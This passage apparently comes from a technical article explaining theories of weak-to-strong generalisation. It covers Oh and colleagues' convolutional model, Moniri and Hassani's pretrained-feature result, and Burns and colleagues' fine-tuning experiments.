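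Oh and colleagues call the second case harmful overfitting, but their bound does not rule out the student doing better than the teacher. The teacher's error rate is about half the share of images that have only hard patterns. If that share is 30%, the teacher is wrong on about 15% of all images, while the bound implies only that the student is wrong on at least 3.6%.

### Correcting labels, then unlearning

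With many more weak labels, the student learns both kinds of pattern before it memorises the noise. Oh and colleagues prove that at some early point in training, the student predicts the true label of every training image, including those the teacher mislabelled. Its test error is then close to zero, even though its predictions still differ from many of its training labels.

In their simulations, the student often got worse after this point, sometimes ending below the teacher's accuracy. They do not prove this, but they offer an explanation based on the logistic loss, which gives more weight to examples whose labels the model fits badly. At the start, all examples have a weight of about 0.5, so the 600 correctly labelled hard patterns outweigh the 300 mislabelled ones. Suppose the student later reaches a score of 3 in favour of the true label on every image. A correct label then has a weight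 of 0.047 and a wrong one 0.953. The total weight is now about 28 for the correctly labelled patterns and about 286 for the mislabelled ones, so further training pushes the student to unlearn the hard pattern.

The simulations used a teacher with an accuracy of 85.1%:

| Weak labels | (a/c)² | What the student did |
|---|---|---|
| 75 | 0.5 | Fitted every label, with test accuracy close to the teacher's |
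| 2,000 | 14 | Ended up more accurate than the teacher |
| 20,000 | 135 | Came close to perfect test accuracy early on, then declined |

All three results broadly agree with the theory, but the simulations are far outside the range the theorems cover. The theorems require images with both kinds of pattern to be much more common than images with only hard ones, but here each made up 30%. They also require d to be at least on the order of the square of the number of true labels. The simulations used 5,000 true labels, whose square is 25 million, but d was only 2,000.

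Oh and colleagues also tested the effect of more weak labels on real images of handwritten digits. Each image combined two digits that were both even or both odd, and the task was to tell which. To create hard patterns, they dimmed the digits 4 to 9 to 2% of their original brightness and surrounded every digit with noise. The student was 1.4 percentage points less accurate than its teacher with 500 weak labels, but more accurate by 2.4 points with 1,000, 2.0 with 1,500, and about 0.7 with 2,000 or 2,500. The student's deficit at 500 labels and its shrinking advantage beyond 1,000 are only suggestive, because each setting had five runs and the student's accuracy had standard deviations of one to four points.

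### Skills from pretraining

The convolutional student starts with random filters, but a large language model begins with features and skills from pretraining. Moniri and Hassani study this advantage in a model where the label has two parts:

y = f_e(xᵀβ_e) + f_h(xᵀβ_h).

The direction β_e stands for something easy but specific to the task, such as the vocabulary of an unfamiliar language, and β_h for something hard but useful across many tasks, such as logical reasoning.

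"Easy" here means that the label is correlated with the feature itself. For example, if f_e(z) = z and f_h(z) = z² − 1, the average product of the label and xᵀβ_e is 1, while the average product of the label and xᵀβ_h is 0 because positive and negative values cancel. The first step of gradient descent from random starting weights depends mainly on such correlations, so it moves the weights towards β_e but not β_h.

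In the theorem, the teacher starts from random weights, takes one step and learns only the easy direction. The student's pretrained weights are already aligned with the hard direction. One step on the teacher's labels aligns them with the easy direction as well, without erasing what was there. (The printed result for the teacher says that its weights have vanishing size along β_h. Random starting weights do not have this property, so the statement can hold only for the change that training makes.)

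The theorem concerns the directions of the first layer's weights, not the student's test error, so it does not establish a weak-to-strong gain. It also covers only a single step, and Moniri and Hassani warn that a student trained for too long on the teacher's labels may forget the hard direction.

A linear student can also combine earlier knowledge with a teacher's labels if it is penalised for distance from its pretrained coefficients. One example in the first section had features with variances 9 and 1, true coefficients (2, 2), a teacher with coefficients (2, 1) and a penalty of λ_s = 1. The teacher's excess error was 1, and a student that started from zero did worse, at 2.61. Suppose instead that the student starts from pretrained coefficients (0, 2), which on their own have an excess error of 36. It then moves 90% of the way to the teacher's first coefficient and halfway to its second,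 ending at (1.8, 1.5). Its excess error is now 0.61, lower than the teacher's, although its features have not changed.

There is some evidence that existing skills account for part of the gain in large language models. On seven language tasks, Burns and colleagues put five weakly labelled examples in the prompt, without changing any weights. For the largest students, this worked about as well as ordinary fine-tuning on weak labels, and sometimes better.

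### How close fine-tuning is to linear

The usual argument for linear models is that fine-tuning barely changes a network's features. Xue and colleagues and Moniri and Hassani both cite Malladi and colleagues for this, although the experimental support varies between tasks. Moniri and Hassani also say that fine-tuning can go beyond the linear regime, which is why they added their non-linear model.

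Burns and colleagues compared three ways of training the student, and measured the average accuracy over some of the language tasks:

| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| A linear layer on the pretrained activations, with true labels | 72% |
| Fine-tuning on weak labels, then a new linear layer with true labels | 78% |
| Fine-tuning on true labels | 82% |

The gap between 72% and 82% shows that a linear layer on frozen final activations is a poor model of full fine-tuning. It does not rule out the other linear approximation from the first section, in which the features are the output's gradients with respect to every weight. That model has far more features than the final layer has activations, so it might reach 82% even though its features stay fixed.

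The 78% accuracy is stronger evidence that features change. Fine-tuning on weak labels changed the final activations so that the true answers were easier to predict with a linear layer. Those activations are the gradients with respect to the last layer's weights, so at least some of the features that are fixed in the linear approximation had changed. But even a small change in the activations can improve a linear layer's accuracy, so these accuracies do not show how far the network had moved from linear behaviour.

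The rise and fall in accuracy during training does not settle the question either. If the features are fixed, accuracy falls because the student learns the teacher's errors in low-variance directions. In the convolutional model, Oh and colleagues attribute the fall to the student unlearning the hard pattern. Of the two explanations, only unlearning should make the true answers harder for a new linear layer to find in the activations, but in the language-model experiment they became easier to find. That experiment used only brief fine-tuning, so unlearning might still occur later.

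For a linear student, one can prove which penalties produce a gain, given the features, the noise and the target. No such theorem exists for choosing α in the confidence loss. Burns and colleagues tuned their methods on smaller models and eight of the 22 language datasets, checking the results against true labels many times. They kept GPT-4 and about half of the language tasks out of this process. The large gains for GPT-4 are therefore good evidence that the settings carried over to a larger model, but they do not guarantee that the settings would work for a new task or teacher.
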